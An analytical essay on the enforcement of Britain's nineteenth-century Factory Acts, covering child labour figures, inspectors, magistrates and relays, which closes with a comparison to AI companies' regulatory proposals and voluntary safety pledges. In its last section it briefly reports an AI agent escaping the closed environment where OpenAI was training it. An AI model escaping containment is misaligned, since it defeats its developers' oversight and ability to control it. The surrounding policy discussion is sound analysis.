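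The fall of 23,000 is close to the 25,000 to 27,000 dismissals that ministers predicted in 1836. Cooke Taylor also reported that the number of children aged nine to thirteen in Manchester factories fell from 21,977 in May 1835 to 10,627 in February 1839. He must have meant a wide district around Manchester, because Tuttle cites a count of only 4,000 children in the town's mills in 1833.

Nardinelli thought the Act sped up a decline in child labour that had already begun for other reasons. Mills were switching from water to steam power and adopting the self-acting mule, a spinning machine that automated some of the spinner's work. Families were also earning more, so they needed their children's wages less.

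These causes don't fit such a sudden fall, though they may explain a decline over several decades. If children made up 14 per cent of the workers in steam mills and 21 per cent in water mills, an overall share of 15.9 per cent means about a quarter of all workers were in water mills. If every water mill had switched to steam by 1838, the share would have fallen only to 14 per cent. Even if children had been three times as common in water mills as in steam mills, which is the top of Nardinelli's range, the switch would have cut the share to about 10 per cent. Galbi adds that self-acting mules became important only in the late 1830s, and that historians strongly disagree about whether family incomes had risen by then.

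The remaining explanations are the law and false returns. Nardinelli argued that owners had no reason to understate the number of children before the Act, because Parliament would hesitate to restrict workers whom an industry plainly needed. But once the limits applied, a twelve-year-old who passed for thirteen could work twelve hours instead of nine. Surgeons could certify a child's age without seeing a baptism record, and the inspectors worried about parents who lied. Some of the 23,000 children may therefore have stayed in the mills, recorded as older than they were.

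Tuttle cites Nardinelli's view that the Acts worked like a low tax on child labour, because fines were small and enforcement was lax. But Nardinelli's own figures show the number of children employed falling by two-fifths in three years, which a low tax would not normally cause. Either the law cost employers more than he allowed, or the returns overstate the fall.

### Why the share rose again

The economist S. J. Chapman compiled another series from the inspectors' returns for his 1904 history of the Lancashire cotton industry. Tuttle reproduces it.

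| Year | Children under 13 as a share of workers |
|---|---|
| 1835 | 13.4% |
| 1838 | 4.7% |
| 1847 | 5.8% |
| 1850 | 4.6% |
| 1856 | 6.5% |
| 1867 | 8.8% |
| 1869 | 10.4% |
| 1870 | 9.6% |

Children's share of the mill workforce more than doubled between 1850 and 1869, with the half-time system in force throughout. Judged by the number of children in the mills, the Acts would seem to have lost most of their effect.

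But the Acts mainly limited hours. If children worked twelve hours a day in 1835 and the legal six and a half in 1869, the mills would have used about 161 hours of children's labour a day per hundred workers in 1835 and 68 in 1869. The share of children in the workforce fell by less than a quarter, but the hours they worked per hundred workers would have fallen by more than half. A child who spent the rest of the day in school and at home was much better off than one who worked twelve hours, although the table counts each as one child worker.

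One later Act increased the number of child workers for a time. In 1874 Parliament raised the minimum age from eight to ten but exempted children who started work before 1875. According to Nardinelli, many children started early so they could keep working after the new minimum took effect. Large and lasting reductions came later. The census figures that Tuttle reproduces show 241,500 workers under fifteen in textiles and dyeing in 1851, 198,300 in 1871 and 141,500 in 1881. More than half of that fall came in the last ten years, when Parliament was also making school compulsory.

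### Factory records and the 1851 census

You and Tertzakian doubt that child labour fell sharply after 1833. Their main source is the paperwork required by the Act of 1844, which made each factory keep a surgeon's certificate and a school attendance record for every child. They found detailed records of this kind for only two businesses, Quarry Bank and the Strutt mills. They searched for the children in these records in the census of 30 March 1851 to see whether it listed them as workers.

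| | Strutt mills | Quarry Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Children aged 8 to 12 at work in census week | 174 | 34 |
| Found in the census | 153 | 31 |
| Recorded with a cotton job | 96 | 20 |
| Recorded as a scholar, or with no occupation | 57 | 11 |

The census missed the jobs of more than a third of the children whom researchers found. The errors were spread over many census districts, so careless officials were not the main cause. Families tended to report older children's jobs and leave out those of younger children, but the reason for an omission was not always obvious. Salome and Jemima Gaunt were both nine and had started at the Strutt mills on the same day, yet the census listed one as a "factory scholar" and the other as a "scholar".

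You and Tertzakian corrected the census by multiplying its count of children in cotton by one and a half, which gave just under 30,000 children aged eight to twelve in the cotton industry of England and Wales. As a check, they applied the ratio of children to men in Quarry Bank's wage books, one to 4.5, to the number of men the census recorded in cotton. That gave 34,000, which they expected to be a little high because large mills employed more children.

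Correcting the census for cotton alone gives 58,000 children under thirteen in the textile industries in 1851, or 72,000 if it missed as many in wool, silk and linen. Nardinelli's figure for 1838 was 33,000. You and Tertzakian conclude that the steep decline after the 1833 Act did not happen.

The record linking is careful, but this comparison can't support such a strong conclusion. The inspectors counted children in regulated factories, while the census recorded occupations, so the census could include a child who wound yarn at home. The 1851 figure also includes eight-year-olds, whom most mills could not legally employ before 1844, and by then the industry had grown for thirteen years. Child employment could have dropped sharply between 1835 and 1838 and then recovered.

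Their figures from the Strutt mills raise more doubt about the official returns. Children under thirteen made up 17.9 per cent of the workforce there in 1838, when the official average was 7.9 per cent. The share rose to 22 per cent in 1841 and fell to 11.5 per cent in March 1844, before that year's Act passed. You and Tertzakian think it unlikely that the share was much higher before 1833. They may well be right, since if it had halved by 1838, more than a third of the workers would have been under thirteen at the start. But their series begins just after the disputed fall, and the Strutts may have been unusual.

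The records also show that children at Quarry Bank lost some jobs to new machines but found others as the mill expanded. The mill had modern equipment by 1851, when 36 of its 406 workers were children. None of them worked on the throstles, improved spinning machines that broke fewer threads and so needed fewer piecers to rejoin them. Sixteen wound yarn, eleven helped at the mules and nine worked in carding, where cotton fibres are combed before spinning.

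### What working men remembered

In *Childhood and child labour in the British Industrial Revolution* (2010), the historian Jane Humphries analysed more than 600 autobiographies by working men. She found that between 1790 and 1850 more children were working, and they were starting younger, both in old trades and in the new factories. Her *Child Labour and the British Industrial Revolution* attributes this partly to machines and new ways of dividing up work, which made children more productive compared with adults. Nardinelli, by contrast, thought that technology was making children less useful.

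Her evidence and Galbi's are compatible up to a point. She looked at working-class boys in every trade, while he looked at the proportion of young workers in cotton mills. The share of the nation's children who worked could have risen while the share of mill workers who were children fell. Both sources also have gaps. Few labourers wrote autobiographies, and those who did were not a random sample, but they were not writing for a factory inspector whom they might have wanted to mislead.

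Humphries also objects to the theory behind Nardinelli's work, which treats child labour as a sensible response to the Industrial Revolution, chosen by individual families in a market. In *Cliometrics, child labor, and the industrial revolution*, Humphries (2000) questions whether this describes how young children actually ended up in appalling workplaces, and says that economic theory cannot replace historical judgment. The disagreement affects how we interpret the decline in child labour. If parents were making the best choice for their children, a legal limit took that choice away, and higher wages were the better remedy. If a father had no real alternative, or the child had no say, the family's sending the child to work does not show that the law did harm.

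The autobiographies also suggest that the law had some effect. According to a VoxEU article, employers turned away or dismissed under-age children often enough that doubts about regulation "may be misplaced". Some of the children were upset because their families needed the money. Others later wrote that the law had saved them from physical collapse.

### What employers gave up

An employer gives up less by accepting a limit when the practice it restricts is already losing its value to him. By 1835 children under thirteen made up about 11 per cent of Manchester's factory workers, according to Nardinelli, and the town had plenty of adults who had grown up in the mills. A Manchester owner who supported the 1833 Act was giving up much less than Robert Owen had when he stopped employing children under ten, so his support is weaker evidence that he would have accepted a limit on something he still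 needed.

The Strutts and the Gregs still wanted to employ children, and the law let them continue. Half-time work gave a large mill cheap labour and a way to train its future adult workers, which most managers had told the royal commission they valued. A complete ban on workers under thirteen would have cost these firms far more, so their ability to live with the Factory Acts does not show whether they would have accepted one.

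Parliament seems to have understood which industry its limits on child labour would hurt most. The silk industry employed a higher proportion of children than any other textile industry, and the 1833 Act exempted silk mills from most of its rules on child labour.

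## How factory inspectors enforced the Acts

From 1833, four inspectors were responsible for enforcing the Factory Acts. To get a mill owner convicted, an inspector had to get into the mill, work out how old the children were and how long they had worked, and then convince local magistrates that the owner had broken the law. Some of those magistrates owned mills themselves. An inspector could fail at any of these stages, and in the late 1840s enforcement of the hours limit in Lancashire broke down almost completely.

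The best-known inspector was Leonard Horner, a serious geologist who had been a linen merchant for 25 years. Friends in the Whig government found him the post in 1833, which he held until 1859, first in Scotland and from 1836 in Lancashire, the centre of the cotton trade. Martin, in *Leonard Horner*, credits him with much of the Acts' success. Cawood (2020), in *Corruption and the Public Service Ethos in Mid-Victorian Administration*, largely agrees, and treats him as an early model of the honest official. Both works draw heavily on Horner's own letters and reports, which are better evidence of what he was trying to do than of how often mills obeyed him.

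### The inspectors and their assistants

Workers did not expect much of the first inspectors. A member of one Yorkshire workers' committee called three of them "a briefless lawyer", "a broken down merchant" and "a poor aristocrat". Each inspector earned £1,000 a year and at first had to pay for his own travel from it. On tour, the inspectors dined with mill owners, stayed in their houses and sometimes borrowed their carriages, so workers suspected them of taking the owners' side.

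According to Cawood, Horner inspected 596 mills in his first five weeks in Lancashire, or about 20 every working day, so his assistants presumably made many of the visits. His district therefore had at least 596 mills for one inspector, or about 120 for each of the five superintendents he had by the end of 1836. Superintendents had no right to enter a mill at will until 1844, when Parliament gave them that right and renamed them sub-inspectors. Martin counts eight of these assistants nationally in 1833, 15 in 1845 and only 20 in 1864, when Parliament extended the law to the potteries. By 1878 there were 55, covering almost all manufacturing.

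Some of the early superintendents were dishonest or idle. Charles Trimmer appeared to be pocketing fines from a case in Macclesfield. Daniel Webster, already notorious for corruption, twice persuaded the Home Secretary to move him to another district. He then came under Horner, who forced him out within a year for taking money from mill owners. Webster's replacement did no work but claimed two weeks' wages when he left. In August 1837 Horner ordered his superintendents never to accept any part of a penalty, and to let people know that superintendents had nothing to gain from a prosecution. He later won them travel expenses and an allowance for nights away from home, which made them less dependent on the owners' hospitality.

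Under the 1833 Act, an inspector could both make rules for the mills in his district and sit as a magistrate to punish anyone who broke them. He could order a constable to find him a room for hearings, and he could imprison for two months an offender who refused to pay a fine.

Parliament took both powers away in 1844, but the new Act limited the inspectors' loss by turning many of their existing rules into law, and Martin says that they had sometimes asked for their powers to be cut. Parliament also required factory owners to notify the inspectors' London office of each mill's location, type of work and power source, which made it harder to run a mill without the inspectors' knowledge. But inspectors could no longer punish anyone without the agreement of the local magistrates, a change Horner came to regret. In 1850, when magistrates refused to convict an owner over unfenced machinery, he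 demanded, without success, that the Home Secretary declare the decision illegal.

### Proving a child's age

In 1834, a factory inspector could not look up a child's date of birth, because England and Wales did not start registering births until 1837. The first children with birth certificates turned nine in 1846 and thirteen in 1850. *Certifying Surgeons, Children's Ages and Physical Growth* (Kirby, 2014) explains that the inspectors soon found they could hardly apply the age limits, because no reliable documents existed.

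The law relied on surgeons to examine each child and certify that he or she was old enough to work. A surgeon who earned his fees from a mill had little reason to be strict. By 1840 the inspectors controlled which surgeons could issue certificates, and the 1844 Act gave inspectors explicit power to appoint them. The inspectors later insisted on men "in whose independence reliance can be placed".

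Even an independent surgeon had to guess a child's age, and Horner tried to make the guess more objective by using height or teeth. The dentist Saunders, in *The Teeth a Test of Age*, urged Parliament to prefer teeth. Horner had conceded that teeth were probably a better guide to age than height, but he cared more about strength and thought teeth were useless for judging it. Saunders replied that a big, healthy-looking child was still growing, and that hard labour might harm such a child more than a slighter one because growth already took so much nourishment.

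Horner's test might pass a sturdy eleven-year-old as thirteen and keep an undersized thirteen-year-old on a child's hours and wages. Saunders had a professional interest in teeth, but his argument fit the law better, because the law set its limits by age. According to Martin, Horner kept telling surgeons to judge by strength and appearance even after birth certificates became available, and to accept documents only in disputed cases. He probably had no legal right to do so.

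An 1838 review of Saunders's pamphlet, also called *The Teeth a Test of Age*, accused employers and workers of widespread deception about children's ages and said no single test would catch it.

Owners also had to keep registers of their workers' hours and collect the children's weekly school vouchers. Horner had to visit a printer himself to get the first time registers made, and he then published model registers in the *London Gazette* and local newspapers so that no owner could plead ignorance. The paperwork helped owners who wanted to comply, but it didn't stop others from recording false hours.

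The value of a school voucher depended on the quality of the school. Horner refused to license teachers he thought incompetent, and took unusual care in awarding money from the fines that the Act set aside for factory schools. He once granted £50 for globes, and gave a Manchester school £10 for music.

### From a visit to a fine

Inspectors seldom took mill owners by surprise. Horner complained in his report for 1838 that "our being in the neighbourhood is speedily known", and that offenders then did everything they could to escape detection. He relied on workers to tell him what he had missed. In 1849 a sub-inspector named Jones visited the Bracewell brothers' mill at Earby and found nothing wrong. That night he received an anonymous message, and he discovered that the mill had been hiding under-age children in the latrines.

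Magistrates were the next obstacle to enforcement. In June 1837 Horner prosecuted the Ashworths of Bolton, who had a good reputation as employers and belonged to the same statistical society as he did. The mill owners sat in court beside the four magistrates and made a public statement after the verdict. Three years later Horner prosecuted them again, using a letter in which Henry Ashworth admitted the offence. The magistrates agreed that the firm had broken the law. But the Act let them excuse an owner who had not been wilfully or grossly negligent, so they acquitted the firm and fined the child's father instead.

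The table shows these two cases alongside one from Bury and two from an official list of prosecutions that The National Archives reproduces. The list must date from after 1850, because one of the charges concerns the Saturday closing time introduced that year.

| Defendant | Offence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ashworths, Bolton, 1837 | Several, including children without age certificates | Three charges dismissed; £3 in fines and £2 11s. costs on three others |
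| Ashworths, 1840 | Illegally employing a child under 13 | Firm acquitted; father fined £1 and costs |
| Harrisons, Heywood, 1843 | A breach by the firm's overlookers | £1 fine |
| William Kirk, Burnley | Two young persons without certificates | £3 fine and £1 costs; another summons withdrawn |
| Samuel Harris, near Abergavenny | Two young persons and two children at work after 2 p.m. on a Saturday | Withdrawn on payment of £1 14s. costs |

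These were trivial sums for a mill owner. When detection is uncertain, a fine must be far larger to outweigh the gain from breaking the law. Cawood thinks it was cheaper for the Ashworths to pay and carry on. According to the list, the Burnley summons was withdrawn in consideration of the state of trade, so an owner could escape a second penalty because business was bad.

Some magistrates were more lenient than others. In January 1837 Horner named the benches at Bury, Rochdale and Huddersfield as the worst for reducing penalties. Yet the Bury magistrates fined the Harrisons in 1843 because they held owners responsible for what their overlookers did. In 1840 a Commons committee criticised the Lancashire magistrates and called for a rule to keep mill owners from hearing factory cases. Such a rule existed by the end of the decade, but at least one bench ignored it.

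### Horner's persuasion and Stuart's leniency

According to Martin, Horner and the other inspectors shared an informal principle of minimal prosecution. When an owner had failed to put up a notice or had incomplete age certificates, Horner usually talked to him and got a promise to comply. He was more willing to go to court over working hours, but even then he generally waited until persuasion had failed or an owner had broken his word.

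He had practical reasons for this, since he needed the owners' cooperation on his next visit and a failed prosecution made him look foolish. He also thought well of the owners at first. In the spring of 1833, while serving on the royal commission, he wrote home from Gloucestershire that the mill children were rosy-cheeked and that any interference would do harm.

Horner changed his mind after arriving in Lancashire. He soon wrote that many owners were violating the Act very grossly and that only making examples of some of them would stop it. He started prosecutions against 114 owners, or about one for every five mills he had inspected. Henry Ashworth told a friend in 1836 that Horner was fair and proper but fined heavily in every town, so that "even the most respectable do not escape". By 1837 Horner was telling Nassau Senior that only the "strong arm of the law" could control owners who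 cared about nothing but money. He still thought the best firms had already learned that good conditions paid.

James Stuart, who took over as inspector for Scotland in 1836, was much more lenient. He preferred what he called "remonstrances" to prosecution. According to Cawood, he also arranged inspectors' meetings for times when Horner was away, so that they could settle doubtful cases gently, and he lobbied two Home Secretaries to reduce penalties that his colleagues had won in court. Martin calls him lax and possibly corrupt. Stuart and Horner feuded for years. In 1848 Stuart proposed changing the seating at meetings, because alphabetical order had always given Horner the first place, and Stuart won that place when they drew lots.

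Contemporaries hinted that mill owners had bribed Stuart or won him over socially, but neither Martin nor Cawood offers proof. His support for relays was also more defensible than it looks, since the inspectors disagreed about whether the law allowed relays, and in 1850 the Court of Exchequer agreed with Stuart. His attempts to undo other inspectors' fines are harder to excuse, because a preference for persuasion would not explain why he interfered in cases where persuasion had already failed.

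### How relays made the ten-hour limit unprovable

At first the inspectors did not object to relays in themselves. The government had expected mills to hire two sets of children, each working half the day. The Wikipedia article *Factory Acts* calls this the true relay system and distinguishes it from false relays, which used staggered turns. In 1837 Horner recommended relays for children and opposed a fixed working day for everyone. By the early 1840s he had changed his mind, probably because he had seen how owners used relays.

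The 1844 Act, which Horner drafted, counted the working day of every child and young person from the moment the first of them started work. If one began at eight and another at ten, both had to stop at the same time. Owners had to set their clocks by a public clock and put up a notice of the hours and mealtimes. Marx says these rules made the twelve-hour day standard in the regulated mills for about three years.

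The Ten Hours Act gave owners a reason to go back to false relays. Under a twelve-hour limit, a mill could run all day with one set of workers, but under a ten-hour limit the owner had to stop the machines earlier or stagger his workers' turns. Some manufacturers told the inspectors that they would ignore the rule in the 1844 Act. They had found it harmless under the twelve-hour limit but now called it a "grievous hardship".

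Suppose a sixteen-year-old works from 5.30 to 8 in the morning, from 10 to 12.30, from 2 to 4.30 and from 6 to 8.30 in the evening. She has worked ten hours out of fifteen. An inspector who finds her at a machine at seven in the evening can't tell from that whether she will exceed ten hours that day. To prove that she did, he must show that she also worked during one of the gaps, when she may have been in another room or even another factory. Some mills divided their workers into 12 or 14 groups and kept changing the members. In December 1848 Horner had statements from 65 manufacturers and 29 overlookers, who all said that no supervision could prevent extensive overwork under such a system.

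The inspectors therefore prosecuted owners for using relays at all, without trying to prove overwork. After many petitions from employers, the Home Secretary, Sir George Grey, sent the inspectors a circular advising them not to prosecute owners for using relays unless there was reason to think that someone had worked too long. Marx dates the circular to August 1848. Cawood quotes almost the same words from a letter of August 1849, but the earlier date makes more sense, since Horner had given up these prosecutions by the summer of 1849. Stuart took the advice and allowed relays throughout Scotland. Horner asked Grey whether this was an order to leave the offenders alone, and Grey answered that he did not intend to interfere with the inspectors' discretion.

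The courts were no more helpful. A Stockport cotton spinner called Eskrigge had shown the local inspector a plan for relays, and the inspector had refused permission. Some months later a man named Robinson, who seems to have been a relative or associate, appeared before the Stockport magistrates for using the same plan. Three of the four magistrates were cotton spinners, including Eskrigge. They acquitted Robinson, and Eskrigge then introduced relays in his own mill. Horner brought ten prosecutions in seven parts of his district, won only one, and gave up. By the end of April 1849, 114 mill owners there were working by shifts, most of them running their machinery for thirteen and a half hours a day and a few for fifteen.

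In the same period employers claimed that workers wanted a longer day, and pointed to the men working twelve to fifteen hours. Horner's 1848 survey, in which most men preferred ten hours, also covered those working overtime. Most of them said they would rather stop after ten hours but had no choice, because so many spinners were out of work that someone else would take their places. Horner strongly supported the ten-hour day, and workers may have told him what he hoped to hear. But they also risked displeasing their employers, so their answers were probably not all biased toward ten hours.

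The Acts of 1850 and 1853 solved the problem by changing what an inspector had to prove. Because the working day now had fixed hours, an inspector who found a sixteen-year-old at her machine at half past seven in the evening had proof of an offence, without having to establish how long she had worked that day. Everyone also had to take meals at the same time, so workers could not cover for each other during breaks. The 1853 Act, which Lord Palmerston asked Horner to draft, applied the same rules to children.

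The fixed day worked much better against relays than against "nibbling", in which owners took a few extra minutes of work at a time. Inspectors still found it almost impossible to build a case against an owner who did this.

### The dispute over fencing machinery

The inspectors' other long dispute with mill owners, besides the one over relays, was about accidents. An engine drove a mill's machines through rotating shafts, many of them near the ceiling. A shaft could catch a worker's clothes and drag him round. The 1844 Act required owners to fence dangerous machinery, but many owners argued that a shaft well above head height did not need a fence, and magistrates often agreed.

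In March 1855 manufacturers formed the Factory Law Amendment Association, with Henry Ashworth as president. It wanted to change the law, but speakers at its first meeting spent much of the time criticising Horner, who was 70. They called his prosecutions "highly disgraceful", accused him of a vindictive spirit and hoped that such "a very old man" would soon retire. The association, which soon renamed itself the National Association of Factory Occupiers, arranged to publish a pamphlet by the writer Harriet Martineau against "meddling legislation". In November it petitioned Grey to dismiss Horner.

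Grey refused. But he had reprimanded Horner that June for provoking the manufacturers and told him to moderate his reports. The reports mattered because the government published them twice a year, newspapers reprinted them and members of Parliament quoted them in debates. Early in 1856 Horner wrote in one report that certain magistrates and manufacturers were deliberately defeating the purpose of the law in recent cases about fencing. He also defended himself against the charge of malice. The Home Office told him to revise the report, but he would not.

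The association failed to get rid of Horner but had more success with Parliament. The Act of 1856 confined the duty to fence shafts and gearing mainly to the parts that women, young persons or children were liable to touch as they passed or worked. An owner who disputed an inspector's demand to fence other parts could go to arbitration. The Act gave employers a narrower law than the one the inspectors had been trying to enforce, which is difficult to reconcile with Martin's judgment that the inspectors' long campaign over fencing was mainly successful.

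Horner retired in November 1859. Within about a month, the remaining inspectors met and proposed to stop recording minor accidents because of the amount of paperwork, although Horner had wanted to keep recording them. Cawood presents this as a sign that Horner's standards depended on him personally. Stopping the records would also have made it harder to show which machines were injuring people.

### What the number of prosecutions can tell us

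Historians have long treated inspection as one of the great innovations of Victorian government. *British Government Inspection, 1832–1875* (1982) quotes a historian who called the period "the age of the inspector". Historians disagree about what the inspectors achieved, and much of the argument is about how often inspectors took cases to court and with what results.

The sociologist W. G. Carson argued in 1979 that breaches were so common among respectable employers that the inspectors could not treat them all as crimes, so they came to accept most offences as a normal part of running a factory and punished only a few. P. W. J. Bartrip and P. T. Fenn replied the next year that Carson gave too much weight to the inspectors' attitudes and too little to the constraints on them. They argued that a handful of inspectors, covering a large territory and enforcing a badly drafted law, had good reasons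 to choose their cases carefully.

A. E. Peacock took a more favourable view in 1984, arguing that the inspectors had prosecuted successfully between 1833 and 1855. The *Economic History Review* carried three responses the following year. Bartrip (1985), in *Success or failure?*, disputed Peacock's use of the word "success". Nardinelli (1985), in *The Successful Prosecution of the Factory Acts*, suggested why the prosecutions had succeeded. Peacock (1985), in *Factory Act Prosecutions*, suggested that the two sides might agree more than they realised. Historians have not settled whether the courts applied the Acts fairly.

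An inspector could have a high conviction rate even if most offences went unpunished. Suppose he knows of 100 offences, prosecutes the 20 with the strongest evidence and wins 18. His conviction rate is 90 per cent, but 82 of the offences bring no penalty. If the magistrates become more hostile, he will bring fewer doubtful cases, and his conviction rate may even rise. Something like this happened in Lancashire in 1849, when Horner stopped bringing relay cases because he had been losing nine in ten. His lost cases disappeared from the figures while the number of mills using relays was growing rapidly.

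Mill owners on the bench might also convict out of self-interest. If Howard Marvel was right that the 1833 Act favoured some mills over others, a magistrate whose own mill could easily comply stood to gain by fining a competitor whose mill could not. A conviction would then show that the Act was being enforced, but not that the magistrate was impartial.

Prosecution counts are also hard to interpret. In *State Intervention in Mid-Nineteenth Century Britain*, Bartrip (1983) points out that a law can produce some obedience even without active inspection, and that nobody can measure how much. A year with few prosecutions might mean that owners were obeying, that inspectors were getting results by persuasion, or that owners had captured the inspectors, and each of these seems to have been true somewhere.

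Obedience is the most likely explanation for the twelve-hour day in Lancashire around 1840, if Horner's estimate that nine mills in ten complied was right. Persuasion is more plausible for missing certificates and notices. Horner had shown in his first months that he was willing to prosecute, so an owner who broke a promise to him could expect a summons. Without that threat, persuasion would have been much weaker.

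By 1849 Horner had stopped prosecuting mill owners over relays because the magistrates would not convict and the Home Secretary would not back him. He still opposed relays and the owners were still breaking the law, so neither leniency nor compliance explains why he stopped. If anyone had been captured by the industry, it was the local magistrates, though "captured" suggests a gradual process and many of them had been mill owners all along.

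The inspectorate came closest to being captured by mill owners in Scotland, under Stuart. He was reluctant to prosecute, and he used his position to help owners whom other inspectors had convicted. Alexander Redgrave, who in 1855 asked the Home Secretary to cancel fines on mill owners and in 1878 became chief inspector, later drew similar complaints. Trade unionists thought him a "masters' man". Horner had also dined with manufacturers, but they tried to have him dismissed, and after he died the cotton spinners' union sent his daughters a tribute to his impartiality.

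## What AI companies have asked governments to do

Inspectors could enforce a Factory Act only once Parliament had decided whom the Act protected, how to prove a breach and what penalty the owner would face. AI companies have been asking governments for rules since 2023, and many of their requests leave at least one of these points undecided. Some requests concern systems that nobody has built yet, and others would require little that the companies don't already do.

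### Licences and inspectors in 2023

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. He called regulation "urgent", according to DailyAI's *OpenAI CEO frames regulation for superintelligent AIs* (2023). When a senator asked what rules he would write, Altman proposed an agency that would license any project above a certain scale of capability and could revoke licences. He also wanted safety standards and independent audits.

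Six days later, Altman and two colleagues went further in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They expected the world to need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, to inspect and audit the most powerful AI projects and restrict their use. They also suggested that developers might agree to limit how much AI capability grew each year. But they wanted companies to be free to build models below a "significant capability threshold" without licences or audits, and they compared the risks of existing systems to those of other internet technologies. The strictest rules would therefore have applied to OpenAI's future models but not to the ones it was already selling.

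The request placed very little burden on OpenAI when it was made, but that is not necessarily a sign of bad faith. If the danger lies in future systems, a sensible law would start with them, and OpenAI was likely to be among the first to reach the threshold.

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, also asked that month for licensing of highly capable models and the data centres that run them. In March, Elon Musk had signed an open letter asking every laboratory to stop training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July. The pause would have hurt OpenAI much more than a company that had not yet released a model.

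### From disclosure to testing

Anthropic asked for something milder in 2025. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a national standard for what developers must disclose about safety, and opposed a plan to bar states from passing AI laws for ten years, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. Amodei noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already published their safety policies, although no federal law required it. A disclosure law would therefore have required little change from those three companies, and more from any competitor that published less.

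In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) explained why he had not asked for more. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so an early law might have created useless paperwork and missed the real risks. Few policymakers were willing to act anyway. He thought the situation had changed by June 2026, partly because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown what AI could do in cyberattacks.

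He therefore proposed that the United States regulate frontier models roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Developers would have to put their models through testing and auditing, and the government could block or reverse the release of one that failed. This would restrict Anthropic much more than disclosure does, because the company would lose the final say over whether to sell its product.

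OpenAI had published its own framework eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that it specified the preemption of state laws far more fully than the thresholds, the methods of measurement or the bodies that would assess models. If Congress passed a law based on the framework, state laws could lose force immediately, before anyone had worked out the details of the duties meant to replace them. In April, Goldman's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reported that critics called OpenAI's earlier policy ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism".

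### The White House accord and companies that prefer fewer rules

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of several AI companies met President Trump at the White House and signed a voluntary accord on what it calls "Super Intelligence". Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia attended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The companies promised internal controls, independent audits and oversight by their boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as telling companies to press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves". *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala) reports that the accord created no legally binding rules, though the White House was considering giving it legal force.

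Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said at the meeting that the public needed to be confident that the technology worked as intended. This is a reason to want audits, but the audits need not be enforced. A year earlier, Meta had refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, complaining that it went beyond the law it was supposed to explain. Signing was also voluntary, but the code set out how a company could comply with a binding statute, the EU's AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both companies seem readier to promise good conduct than to accept detailed rules backed by a regulator, although two agreements are weak evidence of a general attitude.

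### Why Anthropic gave up its promise to pause

Anthropic had made a stronger promise than any in the White House accord. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards each level required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's original explanation that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case.

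The promise lasted less than two and a half years. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic announced a third version of the policy, which it still described as a voluntary framework (Anthropic, 2026). Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, reports that this version dropped the commitment to halt, and that the company said the industry had not reached the consensus on risk it had hoped for. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the world might be less safe as a result.

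According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive also said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member wrote that the new system would let the company respond more flexibly without "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The comparison to Ulysses is apt, since he had himself tied to the mast knowing that he would want to change his mind.

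Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has a separate section of recommendations for the whole industry and an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by 8 July.

Critics see the decision as proof that voluntary promises fail when they start to matter. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its own commitments in the past two years, and that no outside standard prevented this. In November the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision, and counted more than 1,000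 signatures within a week. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they probably did not all want the same thing from Anthropic.

Anthropic's explanation is a reasonable argument for a law but an awkward defence of the original promise. The company already had competitors in 2023, when it said it would pause without waiting for them. If a lone pause is harmful, Anthropic should have made the promise conditional from the start. It may instead have hoped that others would follow, in which case it admitted in February 2026 that they hadn't.

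### Can one company hold back alone?

Semafor reports that Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation. This could mean that a company that slows down may lose business, as a mill owner did if he let his workers go home early. It could also mean that a company may be able to afford the loss but believe that slowing down would do no good, because less careful companies would take the lead.

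Recent events count against a strong version of the first claim. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from the closed environment where the company was training it. OpenAI said the pause came "at a real competitive cost", but it remained one of the leading companies (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Anthropic then delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted the time mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend.

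Investors did not seem to mind the delay. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading on the day the company announced it. One morning's trading proves little, and investors might react very differently to a delay of a year, but a leading company can evidently stop for some weeks without ruining itself.

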